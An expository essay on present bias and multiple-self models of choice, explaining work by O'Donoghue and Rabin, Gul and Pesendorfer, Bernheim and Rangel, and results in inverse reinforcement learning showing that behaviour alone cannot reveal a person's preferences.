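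In an earlier paper, *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin judge whether choices like Ana's are mistakes from the standpoint of an imaginary day before the first decision, when the person weighs all the later days equally. By that standard, the report is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to Ana, and she loses all of it by never writing the report. This reading treats the efforts and benefits as her preference and β as the disturbance. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't require this reading, but they adopt it because it seems natural to them when people are pursuing immediate gratification day by day.

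They also consider a more cautious standard, under which one course of action is better than another only if at least one of the person's selves prefers it and none objects. Whatever day Ana had to write the report, her self on that day would object, so by this standard never writing it isn't a mistake. In the later paper's terminology, she isn't even procrastinating, because the term covers only β-worthwhile tasks. Whether Ana is making a mistake therefore depends on which standard is applied to the same preferences and behavior. Ericson and Laibson similarly prefer the phrase "present-focused preferences" because calling the pattern a bias assumes that it is a mistake.

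### What foresight changes

Foresight makes more difference when a person gives up more the longer she waits. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so missing them means losing 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of utility. The benefit of the report is the same whenever she writes it, so only these losses matter. As before, β is 0.5.

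| Saturday | Cost of writing that day | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Expects to write next week, which feels like 2.5, so waits | Knows she will write next week, which feels like 2.5, so waits |
| 2 | 5 | Expects to write next week, which feels like 4, so waits | Knows that waiting means writing in week 4, which feels like 6.5, so writes |
| 3 | 8 | Expects to write next week, which feels like 6.5, so waits | Has already finished |
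| 4 | 13 | Has to write | Has already finished |

A person without present bias would write on the first Saturday. The sophisticated person loses a little by waiting a week, while the naive one misses the best film of the month.

Foresight can do harm when the pleasant part comes first. Suppose the same person has a free ticket for just one of the four films. Without present bias, she would wait for the best one. If she is naive and has a β of 0.5, she holds out until the third week and then gives in. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in during the third week and miss the best film anyway, so she would go in the second week. In the first week she foresees that too, and goes to the mediocre film. An observer could easily conclude that she cares little about films.

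Sophisticated people can also start unpleasant work earlier than someone with no self-control problem. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a student who would most like to write a paper on Saturday but knows she would put it off until Sunday, when her favourite sport is on. She writes it on Friday night, although she will write it less well then, because she doesn't trust herself to write it on Saturday. Someone watching her could mistake this for diligence.

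Present bias can also show up in behaviour other than a demand for commitment. Suppose a person must do a job on one of three days. Doing it on the first day costs nothing and earns 1 later, doing it on the second costs 5 and earns 8 later, and doing it on the third costs 1 and earns nothing. On the first day, a naive person with a β of 0.5 values doing the job now at 0.5 and doing it on the second day at 1.5 (0.5 × 3), so she waits. On the second day, doing the job feels like a loss of 1 (0.5 × 8 − 5) and waiting feels like a loss of only 0.5, so she waits again. She ends up losing 1, although she could have gained 1 by doing the job on the first day. Nobody with consistent preferences over time would do that, so her behaviour is evidence of inconsistency even though she would never have asked for a commitment.

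Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. In their later paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin model partly naive people, who know they have present bias but underestimate it. They prove that however small the underestimate, there is some set of tasks on which the person will procrastinate. They also show that adding an option can cause procrastination. An employee might join a pension plan at once if it offered a single investment, but never join one with a long menu, because every day she plans to study the menu tomorrow. Her intentions depend on the long-run benefit, but whether she acts on them depends mostly on how the effort today compares with the loss from one more day's delay. People may therefore put off important projects more than trivial ones.

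Delay can also be sensible if the effort varies from day to day and an easier day may come. Rabin and O'Donoghue, in *Incentives for Procrastinators*, find that when an employer can't see which days are hard, the best available scheme typically involves a penalty for delay that grows over time. Delay can also mislead an observer. If the "present" that gets extra weight lasts only an instant, a sophisticated person waiting for an easy day behaves exactly like a consistent person who values finishing the task less, so the observer would see no conflict. This is one of several ways in which choices alone can fail to identify these models.

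### Plans abandoned halfway

Ana might also do the background reading for the report and then give up. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a project as a graph, in which points are stages of progress and arrows are steps that take effort. The person looks for the route to the goal that takes the least total effort, counting the effort of the next step in full and multiplying that of all later steps by β. She takes one step and then repeats the calculation from the new point. They assume she is naive, so she doesn't expect the second calculation to give a different result.

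In their simplest case of abandonment, a project has two steps costing 1 and 4, a final reward of 7, and β is 0.5. At the start, the costs feel like 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the reward feels like 3.5, so the person begins. After the first step, the remaining cost is a full 4 and the reward still feels like 3.5, so she quits. She has incurred a cost of 1 and gained nothing, when finishing would have left her 2 ahead. If she could split the second step into a part costing 1 followed by a part costing 3, she would finish, because the remaining cost would always feel like less than 3.5.

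The graph can also represent a story the economist George Akerlof told about himself: every day for months, he decided to send a package the next day. Suppose sending it takes 6 units of effort and each day of delay is as bad as 1 more unit. Because he gives future effort half weight, waiting until tomorrow feels like 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, which is less than 6, so he waits. If he sends the package after 30 days, the total is 36 units instead of 6. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever a present-biased person ends up spending vastly more effort than necessary, the graph must contain a large structure like this one, in which the person repeats the same small postponement.

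They treat the costs on the arrows as real and those costs multiplied by β as the person's evaluation of them. This is the modeller's decision, and O'Donoghue and Rabin made the same one. The graph does show how little an observer can learn from one abandoned project. In the two-step example, anyone with a β between 1/3 and 4/7 would start and then quit. Someone without present bias would do the same if they discovered after the first step that the reward was worth only 3.

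### A planner, a doer and the cost of self-control

In the models so far, only one self exists at a time. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) thought earlier economists had studied inconsistency and commitment without dealing directly with self-control. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, they proposed that a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer exist together. Monday's doer considers only the 6 units of effort. The planner cares about every day and sees a gain of 4, but only the doer can act. So the planner has to influence the doer, either by using guilt to make idleness less enjoyable or by adopting rules that remove some options.

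Shefrin and Thaler assumed, before anyone had observed a choice, that the planner cares about a person's whole life and each doer cares only about a moment. This assumption, rather than evidence from Ana's choices, makes it tempting to identify her with the planner.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 model, which Ericson and Laibson describe, treats a decision as a two-move game between a long-run self and the current short-run self. The long-run self first chooses how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants. Then the short-run self acts. Both selves have the same preferences about the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. Suppose that writing a report would raise the long-run self's utility by 4, and that the self-control needed to make today's short-run self write it would lower that utility by 3. The long-run self would exert the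 self-control, for a net gain of 1. If self-control lowered its utility by 5 instead, the long-run self would do better to give in. Making a binding plan for tomorrow is much easier, because today's short-run self doesn't care about tomorrow.

This changes what an observer can infer from Ana's evening of television. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, Ana loses 4 by their long-run standard. In Fudenberg and Levine's, she may have correctly judged that the effort of resisting television would outweigh the benefit of writing the report. The long-run self's payoffs, including the cost of self-control, serve as the true preference, and the short-run self is the source of disturbance. But Fudenberg and Levine note that the same equations could describe one self with two subsystems, in which case there may be no separate self in Ana whose preferences an observer could favor.

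*Timing and Self Control* credits models of this kind with explaining a wide range of behaviour, including the pair of choices that Savage revised and how having other things on one's mind affects decisions. It also identifies a weakness they share with the quasi-hyperbolic model. Because the short-run self lasts for a fixed time, the models can't explain strong evidence that the effect of a delay changes continuously with its length. The sharp line between "now" and "later" is a convenience, so it would be risky to infer from it where one self ends and the next begins.

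### Cues that take over

In 2004 Bernheim and Rangel proposed a model of addiction in which a person is in either a "cold" or a "hot" state. In the cold state she considers all the consequences of her actions, including the chance of becoming hot. Cues such as a familiar bar or the smell of smoke can tip her into the hot state, which overrides her preferences rather than changing them, and she takes the drug. The more she has used it in the past, the more likely a cue is to do this.

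While she is cold, she can manage the risk by choosing whether to go to a party where people will be using, stay at home, or enter a clinic where the drug is unavailable. An observer who sees her pay for the clinic and later use the drug need not suppose that she changed her mind. Her preferences stay the same throughout, but her behaviour follows them only some of the time. So Ericson and Laibson list the model under both single-self and multiple-self models.

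Bernheim and Rangel justified treating hot choices as mistakes by citing neuroscience research. It suggests that addictive drugs interfere with how the brain learns to predict pleasure, so that the urge to use a drug can far exceed the enjoyment it brings. This is better support than an appeal to what seems natural, but it depends on the biology being right and doesn't obviously extend to Ana, who is not addicted to television. It also doesn't make all drug use a mistake, because in the model a person may choose the drug even while cold.

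### Temptation as part of the preference

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2001 that economists could explain much of the same behaviour without any conflict between selves. In their model, people have preferences about which options are available to them as well as about what they choose. If Ana would rather spend the evening in a library with no television than at home with one, even though she would write the report in either place, this is simply one of her preferences.

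They represent such preferences with two functions. One, u, measures how good each option would be if it were the only one available. The other, v, measures how tempting it is. The value of a set of options A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

The person chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v, and pays a cost if something more tempting was available. Let writing have a u of 4 and a v of 0, and let television have a u of 0. The results depend on how tempting television is:

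| Options available | Weak temptation (v of television is 3) | Strong temptation (v of television is 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 4, writes | 4, writes |
| Writing or television | 4 − 3 = 1, writes | 6 − 6 = 0, watches television |
| Television only | 0, watches television | 0, watches television |

When the temptation is strong, Ana behaves much as she would with present bias, and would pay to have the television removed because removing it changes what she does. When the temptation is weak, she would still pay to have the television removed, even though she would never have turned it on. Ericson and Laibson point out that present bias doesn't predict this. A sophisticated person with present bias pays for a commitment only if it changes her behaviour. Researchers could therefore help distinguish temptation from present bias by asking whether people will pay to avoid temptations they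 would resist anyway. Some people may even want the temptation there, because they take pride in resisting it.

The mathematics determines more in this model, since Gul and Pesendorfer derive u and v from how a person ranks sets of options, but it doesn't determine how an observer should regard v. Gul and Pesendorfer treat temptation as part of what the person wants, so if Ana watches television under strong temptation, she has made no mistake, although she would have been better off in the library. Someone else could accept every number in the table and still say that only u reflects her values. On that view, writing is better by 4, and v represents the disturbance.

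### Separating two systems in a record of choices

Most of these models start with the split and work out what the person will do. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, work in the other direction, and show how to recover two systems from choices. Researchers have used a similar division to study what people watch on social media. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, a deliberate system takes control with probability α and always picks the best available option. Otherwise an intuitive system picks at random, with each option's chance proportional to a weight that may reflect how familiar or eye-catching it is:

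chance of choosing x = (1 − α) × (weight of x ÷ total weight of the options) + α if x is the best option.

They prove that if a person's choices fit this pattern, an observer who knows how often the person picks each option from every pair and every set of three can uniquely recover α, the weights and the deliberate ranking. The method relies on how the odds between two options change when a third is added. If the intuitive system worked alone, adding z would leave the odds of x against y unchanged. But the deliberate system gives the best option a bonus that adding z doesn't reduce, so the best option's odds against each of the others improve.

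In one example, a person chooses x least often in every pair and every set of three that includes it. An observer who went by frequency would rank x last. But the odds of x against y rise from 2:3 in a pair to 11:12 when z is added. Applying the method gives an α of 1/5 and puts x first in the deliberate ranking. Because x has a low intuitive weight, the person usually overlooks it when choosing without thought. The model predicts that when all four options are available, the person will choose x most often, at 28% against 24% for each of the others.

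This improves on choosing a split beforehand, but its value depends on what the two systems represent. Masatlioglu and Vu assume in their main model that deliberation never errs. They also note that the same equations fit a person who sometimes follows a ranking recommended by someone else and otherwise chooses at random. In that case, the recovered ranking would be the recommender's. If Huck Finn's choices fitted the model, for example, the ranking attributed to deliberation might well be his town's.

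Masatlioglu and Vu's own test shows how much the labels "deliberate" and "intuitive" matter. They analysed an earlier experiment in which 88 people chose between small payments, from 7 guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks. Their model fitted the results about as well as a rival with twice as many adjustable numbers. To fit it, they supplied the deliberate ranking themselves, based on the most common pattern of choices, and put the earliest payment first. In the fitted model, the intuitive system put the most weight on the latest payment. This is the reverse of the planner and the doer, where the thoughtful part of the person waits.

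## Proofs that choices alone do not reveal preferences

Masatlioglu and Vu can recover a deliberate ranking from choices only because they assume that one system always takes the best option and that the other follows a particular formula. Under weaker assumptions, more explanations fit the same choices. Economists and computer scientists have proved how many more, and some of the proofs are only a few lines long.

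### Enough rankings explain anything

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would choose from every possible menu but knows nothing about the circumstances. The observer may attribute several rankings to the person, as long as each choice is the best available option under at least one ranking. The paper proves that n − 1 rankings are always enough to explain choices among n options.

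Three dishes are enough to show how this works. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking can produce both choices. Two can:

- steak, then chicken, then frog's legs
- frog's legs, then chicken, then steak

The first ranking explains why the customer orders steak from the full menu. The second explains why he orders chicken when there are no frog's legs, because it ranks chicken just below them. Since one ranking is the reverse of the other, they can also explain any choice from any pair of dishes. They can't explain ordering chicken from the full menu, but an observer who saw that could put a different dish in the middle of the rankings.

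The general proof works the same way. It starts with any option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other n − 1 options, it uses a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu must be missing some option, because the person doesn't choose b from the full menu. The ranking that puts the missing option first then explains the choice, since b is the best option available.

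We learn little about a person from an explanation that would have fitted any choices. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest counting the rankings an explanation needs and taking it more seriously when it needs only a few. They prove that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than n − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. So if just two rankings fit someone's choices among 20 dishes, those choices show a real regularity.

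But the smallest number of rankings can be a poor guide to what the person has in mind. Some diners always order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they think the cheapest is undrinkable. With 16 wines on the list, it takes four rankings to explain this habit. If a voter always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale, it takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates, although Kalai and colleagues think the voter may just be balancing two opposed considerations. The customer who switched to steak may not have two rankings either. Amartya Sen suggested that the customer learns something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. In that case the customer's preferences have stayed the same, such as preferring steak from a good kitchen and chicken from a doubtful one.

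In these explanations, one ranking controls each choice. Other models combine the preferences of several selves in every decision, as when a planner uses guilt to influence a doer. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, prove that such a model typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves, even if the researcher fully specifies how the preferences combine. In an earlier working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they found that under one further assumption, a model typically needs at most five utility functions to explain each inconsistency. Someone defending the model could therefore explain away each new inconsistency by adding a few more selves.

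Ana's evening choices could contradict the planner-doer model because it has only two selves, each with a fixed concern. If they did, an economist who was free to add more selves, such as one for Wednesdays, could always make the model fit. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are, and this will usually have to come from a source other than the choices they are trying to explain.

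### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Computer scientists run into a similar problem in reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and computes the goals that would explain it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function, R, which scores each action in each situation, combined with a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, foresight and biases. The observer has to infer both R and the planner from behaviour alone.

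Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. To prove this, they imagine a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. Someone with such a planner would behave the same way whether they wanted world peace or wanted to collect spoons.

They then construct three explanations that fit whatever a person does. Applied to Ana, they look like this:

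| Ana's reward function | Ana's planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest score |
| −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest score |
| 0 for everything | Acts as Ana does, whatever the scores |

In the first row, Ana is perfectly rational and wants to spend Wednesday evening watching television. In the second, watching television is the worst thing she could do by her own standards, and she chooses it for that reason. In the third, she has no goals. All three explanations correctly predict that she watches television.

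A more sensible explanation is that Ana wants to finish the report and plans with present bias. But this has a mirror image too. If p is her planner, let −p be the planner that reverses every score it receives and then does what p would do with the result, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Give this planner the opposite of Ana's goals and the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R).

The mirror-image Ana wants to miss her deadlines and get into trouble with her manager. She pursues these aims so badly that she occasionally hands in a good report on time.

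More observations would not help, because Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and all the explanations fit those choices equally well. This makes the problem worse than the better-known ambiguities in reward inference. Some of those are harmless. Doubling all of Ana's utilities, for example, does not change what she prefers. An observer who knows that someone always chooses optimally can resolve most of the other ambiguities by watching that person in enough different environments.

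Asking Ana doesn't solve the problem by itself, because what she says is also behaviour. If she says on Friday that she regrets the delay, the mirror-image Ana would say the same, but she would be misreporting her feelings, just as consistently as she mismanages her time.

An assistant that acts on Ana's behalf without knowing which explanation of her behaviour is right could serve her badly. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, it does badly under some reward function compatible with her behaviour. Under that function, it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest shortfall possible under any reward function.

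### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the planner and the reward function. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. So any explanation that fits already contains a description of the behaviour, and can't be much shorter than the shortest such description.
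2. Each explanation in the table needs only a description of the behaviour and a few fixed instructions, such as "score whatever she does as 1 and take the highest score".
3. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

A mirror image is about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs to the program. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana wants the report finished or wants it late.

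They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the ones in the table. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of that difference and many similar details. It would also need a judgement about which influences are biases, and people disagree about that.

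The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Ana is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing the scores, take little space. This requirement seems fair. Even if they are wrong about how long the sensible explanation is, its mirror image would still be about as simple.

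The proofs show that an observer needs more than Ana's behaviour and a preference for simplicity to reject the mirror-image story. Nobody who knew her would believe the story, and the proofs give no reason to. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

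Evidence about how Ana's brain produces her behaviour might help more, since the theorems are only about the behaviour. Neuroscientists might find, for instance, that her brain compares options, which would count against the explanation that she has no goals. They may find it harder to rule out the mirror image, because picking the highest score and picking the lowest of the reversed scores might be two descriptions of the same brain.

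### When the observer already knows the bias

Most researchers rule out strange planners by assuming that people choose rationally or have one particular bias. This leaves far fewer explanations, but usually more than one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods of economists and machine-learning researchers and finds that both face this problem, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour even if everyone is rational.

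For some purposes this hardly matters. Rawat and Rust describe a project that estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Reward functions that fit equally well make the same predictions in conditions like those already observed, but they may make different predictions about what people would choose in new conditions or without bias.

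When a person's choices look random, two different accounts of their preferences can make the same predictions. Suppose Joe takes cake on 60% of his visits to the cafeteria. An economist might say that Joe takes what he prefers each time, but his tastes vary between visits for reasons nobody else can see. A machine-learning researcher might say that his tastes are steady but he also gets a reward for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the two accounts are statistically indistinguishable in their standard forms. An observer could therefore predict exactly how often Joe takes cake without knowing whether he values being unpredictable.

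With present bias, the remaining ambiguity affects exactly what an observer would want to know. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. A woman can buy a membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises she enjoys the benefits one step later. She discounts hyperbolically, so a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away counts for a third. She is naive about this. The first column below gives Skalse and Abate's numbers, and the second describes another woman who discounts in the same way:

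| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the first woman values buying the membership and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys it. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. The second woman just likes being a member. Buying is worth 1 to her and exercising is worth −1, so she also buys the membership and goes home. They make the same choices by the same margins. Even if their choices were noisy, with smaller margins making errors more likely, they would exercise equally often, so we couldn't tell them apart even with an unlimited record of their choices in this setting.

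Yet they need opposite advice. If they gave later rewards their full weight, exercising would be worth 14 to the first woman and −1 to the second. An observer trying to correct their present bias would know exactly how strong it was, but not which woman should exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs are common. In nearly every environment with a fixed number of steps, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under one way of discounting but different behaviour under a second way, as long as the two ways treat the first step of delay differently. This holds for naive people, sophisticated people, and people they call resolute, who stick to their original plan even after their preferences change. The result applies to predicting how Ana would behave without present bias from how she behaves now.

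This case is more hopeful than the mirror image because the theorem covers behaviour in only a single environment. Suppose someone offers each woman, one step ahead, a free contract that obliges her to exercise. The first values it at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and signs, while the second values it at −1/2 and refuses. A new kind of choice can therefore distinguish people whose ordinary choices are identical, provided the observer already knows how they discount.

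### Estimating the bias from a record of choices

Economists usually have to estimate the strength of someone's present bias from the same choices they use to infer the person's preferences. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) begin *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* by proving that this is impossible without further assumptions. Whatever values a researcher picks for β (the extra discount on everything after today) and δ (ordinary patience), some set of utilities will fit the choices exactly.

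The proof works backwards from the last period. There is no future to consider in that period, so the person's choices show how they value each option relative to a reference option, whose utility the researcher sets at zero. One period earlier, the researcher uses the chosen β and δ to calculate how much the future should affect the person's choices, and attributes the rest to their utility in that period. Repeating this for each earlier period produces a perfect fit, even if the researcher picks the wrong β, because the inferred utilities compensate for the error.

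One way around this problem is to find something that affects the future but not the pleasure of today's choice. In Abbring and colleagues' margarine example, buying a brand this week can make a household loyal to it later. Rival brands' current prices help predict their future prices, and so whether that loyalty is worth having, but they don't change how much anyone enjoys this brand today. Any response to those prices therefore indicates how much weight the household gives the future. Abbring and colleagues prove that, for sophisticated people, two such assumptions usually narrow β and δ to a limited number of possible pairs, and in some cases to one.

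Even then, the estimates can be poor. A person comparing today with tomorrow multiplies tomorrow's utility by β times δ, so choices over two periods reveal only the product. A third period can separate β from δ, but only through a small effect that is hard to detect in noisy data. Abbring and colleagues simulated the choices of a million people over three periods, with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5. They recovered both numbers from the exact probabilities of each choice, but when they drew 100 data sets with ordinary sampling variation, the estimates were scattered along the curve on which β times δ is 0.4.

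That curve also passes through a β of 1 and a δ of 0.4, which would describe a very impatient person with no present bias. By the long-run standard that O'Donoghue and Rabin use, this person makes no mistakes, while someone with a β of 0.8 may make many. An earlier study of margarine purchases, which Abbring and colleagues cite, allowed only for steady impatience and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. Taken literally, this means households give next week less than half the weight of this week. But the low estimate could partly reflect present bias, which shows up as ordinary impatience in a model without β.

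Abbring and colleagues recommend looking more directly for preference reversals and for people who choose to restrict their own options. Reversals also need interpreting. In Richard Thaler's example, someone chooses one apple today over two tomorrow, but would choose two apples in a year and a day over one in a year. That person may just be unusually hungry today. To rule that out, the researcher has to assume that an apple would be about as welcome on any of those days.

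### Assumptions that restore an answer

Mindermann and Armstrong call the extra premises an observer needs "normative assumptions". They hope that an observer with enough data could start from a few of these assumptions and infer the rest. Psychologists can investigate the factual parts of these premises, but no experiment can settle which choices ought to count.

One option is to assume that the observer knows the person's bias. Programs that infer preferences from biased behaviour do this by including a model of the bias. Whether Ana's choices change as a deadline approaches and whether she foresees the change are factual questions. Calling the change a bias is a judgement, which is why Ericson and Laibson avoid the word. The judgement is easy when a social security number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, because nobody thinks the number is a good reason to pay more. It is much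 harder with temptation, which Gul and Pesendorfer treat as part of what a person wants.

An observer could instead trust the choices people make in certain situations, such as when they understand the options, are calm, or face a simple choice with immediate results. Suppose the observer assumes that Ana gets what she wants when she picks tea over coffee. For drinks, this rules out the mirror-image Ana, who always ends up with what she likes least. If the observer also assumes that Ana's planner doesn't reverse itself between the kitchen and her desk, the mirror-image Ana is ruled out for reports too.

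Whether Ana understood her options is mostly a factual matter, though someone has to decide how much understanding is enough. Psychologists can also find out whether people choose differently when they are hungry or upset. But that wouldn't show that the calm choice is the one to trust, as Huck Finn's considered decision to turn Jim in makes clear. Even Bernheim and Rangel, who use neuroscience to support their selection of which situations count, need the observer to accept that a choice based on a false prediction of pleasure shouldn't count.

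The observer could also believe what people say about themselves. If Ana's regret on Friday is sincere and accurate, this rules out the mirror-image Ana. Whether people report their preferences honestly and accurately is a factual question, and Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases and that changing the order of questions can change how they describe their values. If Ana gives one answer when asked about her career first and another when asked about her evenings first, both may be sincere. Researchers can measure how much the answers differ, but choosing between them is a judgement about which should represent her values.

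## Arguments about which self's preferences should count

Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding whose preferences count when a person's choices conflict. A choice between two snacks shows how the rules differ. Ravi orders an apple for next week, but when the day comes he takes a packet of crisps. He has eaten plenty of both and isn't confused about either. Suppose the crisps give him 6 units of pleasure while he eats them, and the apple gives him 2 while he eats it and 6 later through better health. Ravi has a β of 0.5, so he gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate, and he has no other discounting.

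| When Ravi compares them | Apple | Crisps |
|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| On the day | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 | 6 |
| With β set to 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 6 |

### Judging as if β were 1

An economist who uses the long-run criterion judges Ravi's choices as if his β were 1, which is how O'Donoghue and Rabin judged procrastination. The apple is then better by 2 units, and taking the crisps is a mistake. The criterion is convenient because it ranks any two options and measures the size of every mistake.

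Bernheim objects that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds tend to regret having worked too much. He wonders whether the economists who favour the criterion are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. The deathbed regrets are weak evidence against the criterion, which gives every day equal weight and doesn't favour work over family. Bernheim (2008) raises a stronger objection in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, where he reads the same formula the other way round. On this reading, Ravi's true preferences halve a benefit for every step of delay, and his mistake is an anxious "future bias" that makes him overrate distant benefits when he plans. If the week's wait is one step and the wait for better health is another, then a week ahead the apple is really worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5 to him and the crisps are worth 3, so his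 mistake was ordering the apple.

Both readings predict the same behaviour. Researchers using brain scans have found that different regions respond to immediate and delayed rewards, but that doesn't show which response is the bias. Bernheim concludes that favouring one of a person's conflicting objectives is an arbitrary judgement by an outsider. "Arbitrary" may be too strong, because an outsider can have reasons, but they have to come from something other than Ravi's choices.

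### Improvement for every self

Under O'Donoghue and Rabin's more cautious standard, one outcome counts as better than another only if no self objects. Last week's Ravi objects to the crisps and today's Ravi objects to the apple, so neither snack counts as better. The standard still excludes some outcomes, such as giving him a bruised apple when a fresh one costs the same.

It is harder to say what tomorrow's Ravi would prefer. If he cares only about the present and the future, he would rather have eaten the apple, because the pleasure of the crisps is over. If he also likes having enjoyed yesterday's lunch, he may prefer the crisps. His choices can't show which is true, because nobody can choose what they ate yesterday. Economists who apply the rule have often assumed that people don't care about their past, which Bernheim considers arbitrary and probably false. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*,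 Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out that this assumption has an odd consequence. The rule then gives no grounds for criticizing a person who saves all their money for the last day of their life, even a person with no present bias, because any other plan would leave the last self with less.

### Never chosen when the other is available

Bernheim and Rangel's own rule, which Thoma defends, ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. It doesn't require dividing the person into selves. Ravi chose each snack while the other was available, so again neither ranks above the other. If the apple's health benefit were more than 8 units, he would choose it both in advance and on the day, and it would rank higher.

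Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule gives the same results as asking whether every self gains, provided each self has a consistent ranking and could face any menu. The rule also covers people whose choices don't divide neatly into consistent selves. Jay, for instance, prefers job A to B, B to C, and C to A when he compares them in pairs. Suppose he takes A when all three are on offer. He never takes B when A is available, so the rule ranks A above B. He never takes C when B is available, so it ranks B above C. But he takes A from the full menu, where C is also available, so it doesn't rank C above A. The resulting ranking therefore has no cycle, even though Jay's pairwise preferences do.

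This always works because "better than" cannot form a cycle. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, a person offered all three could never choose any of them, but people offered a menu do choose something.

Partial answers can be useful too. In Bernheim's example, someone will accept anything between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. An economist can conclude that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them without deciding which answer is true.

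Under this rule, no choice that the observer has accepted as evidence counts as a mistake, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more options. But the rule often gives no ranking for long plans. Ravi could carry out a plan through many sequences of decisions, and in some of them each day's self gets a chance to give up later benefits for earlier ones. The rule ranks one plan above another only if the first is still better when its benefits are multiplied by β for every day of waiting and the second plan's benefits are multiplied by β only once. With a daily β of 0.95, a benefit 30 days away counts for about 21% of its value in the first plan and 95% in the second. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may therefore settle questions about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

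### Discarding suspect choices

An observer can get more answers from the rule by applying it only to welfare-relevant choices, meaning those the observer accepts as evidence of what is good for the person by the person's own standards. Choices that rest on a misunderstanding or a lapse of attention are easy to discard. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, American visitors to Britain often get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. An observer would not take this as evidence that they wanted to be hit.

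Ravi understood his options, so an observer needs a different kind of reason to discard one of his choices. They might discard his choice of crisps because temptation distorts people's judgement in the moment, or his choice of the apple because people who choose in advance think too abstractly and don't appreciate how good the crisps will be. Bernheim and Rangel describe both positions and argue that choices alone can't settle the matter. The rule gives a clear answer once either choice is discarded, but only because the observer has already decided which one should count.

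Ravi could try to settle the question himself by choosing which of his choices should count. But he would have to do this before lunch, when the crisps are still some way off, so a self much like the one who ordered the apple would be deciding. If the observer gives that decision special authority, someone can ask Ravi to choose whether it should have that authority, then ask the same about his answer, with no natural place to stop. Ferreira's method, which asks people which past choices they would want to make again, has the same problem because they answer after lunch, when the craving has gone.

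Another idea is to go with the snack Ravi prefers most often. On almost every day of the year he would prefer the apple, as he did when he ordered, so counting days favours the apple. But if people mostly choose snacks when they are about to eat them, counting actual decisions favours the crisps.

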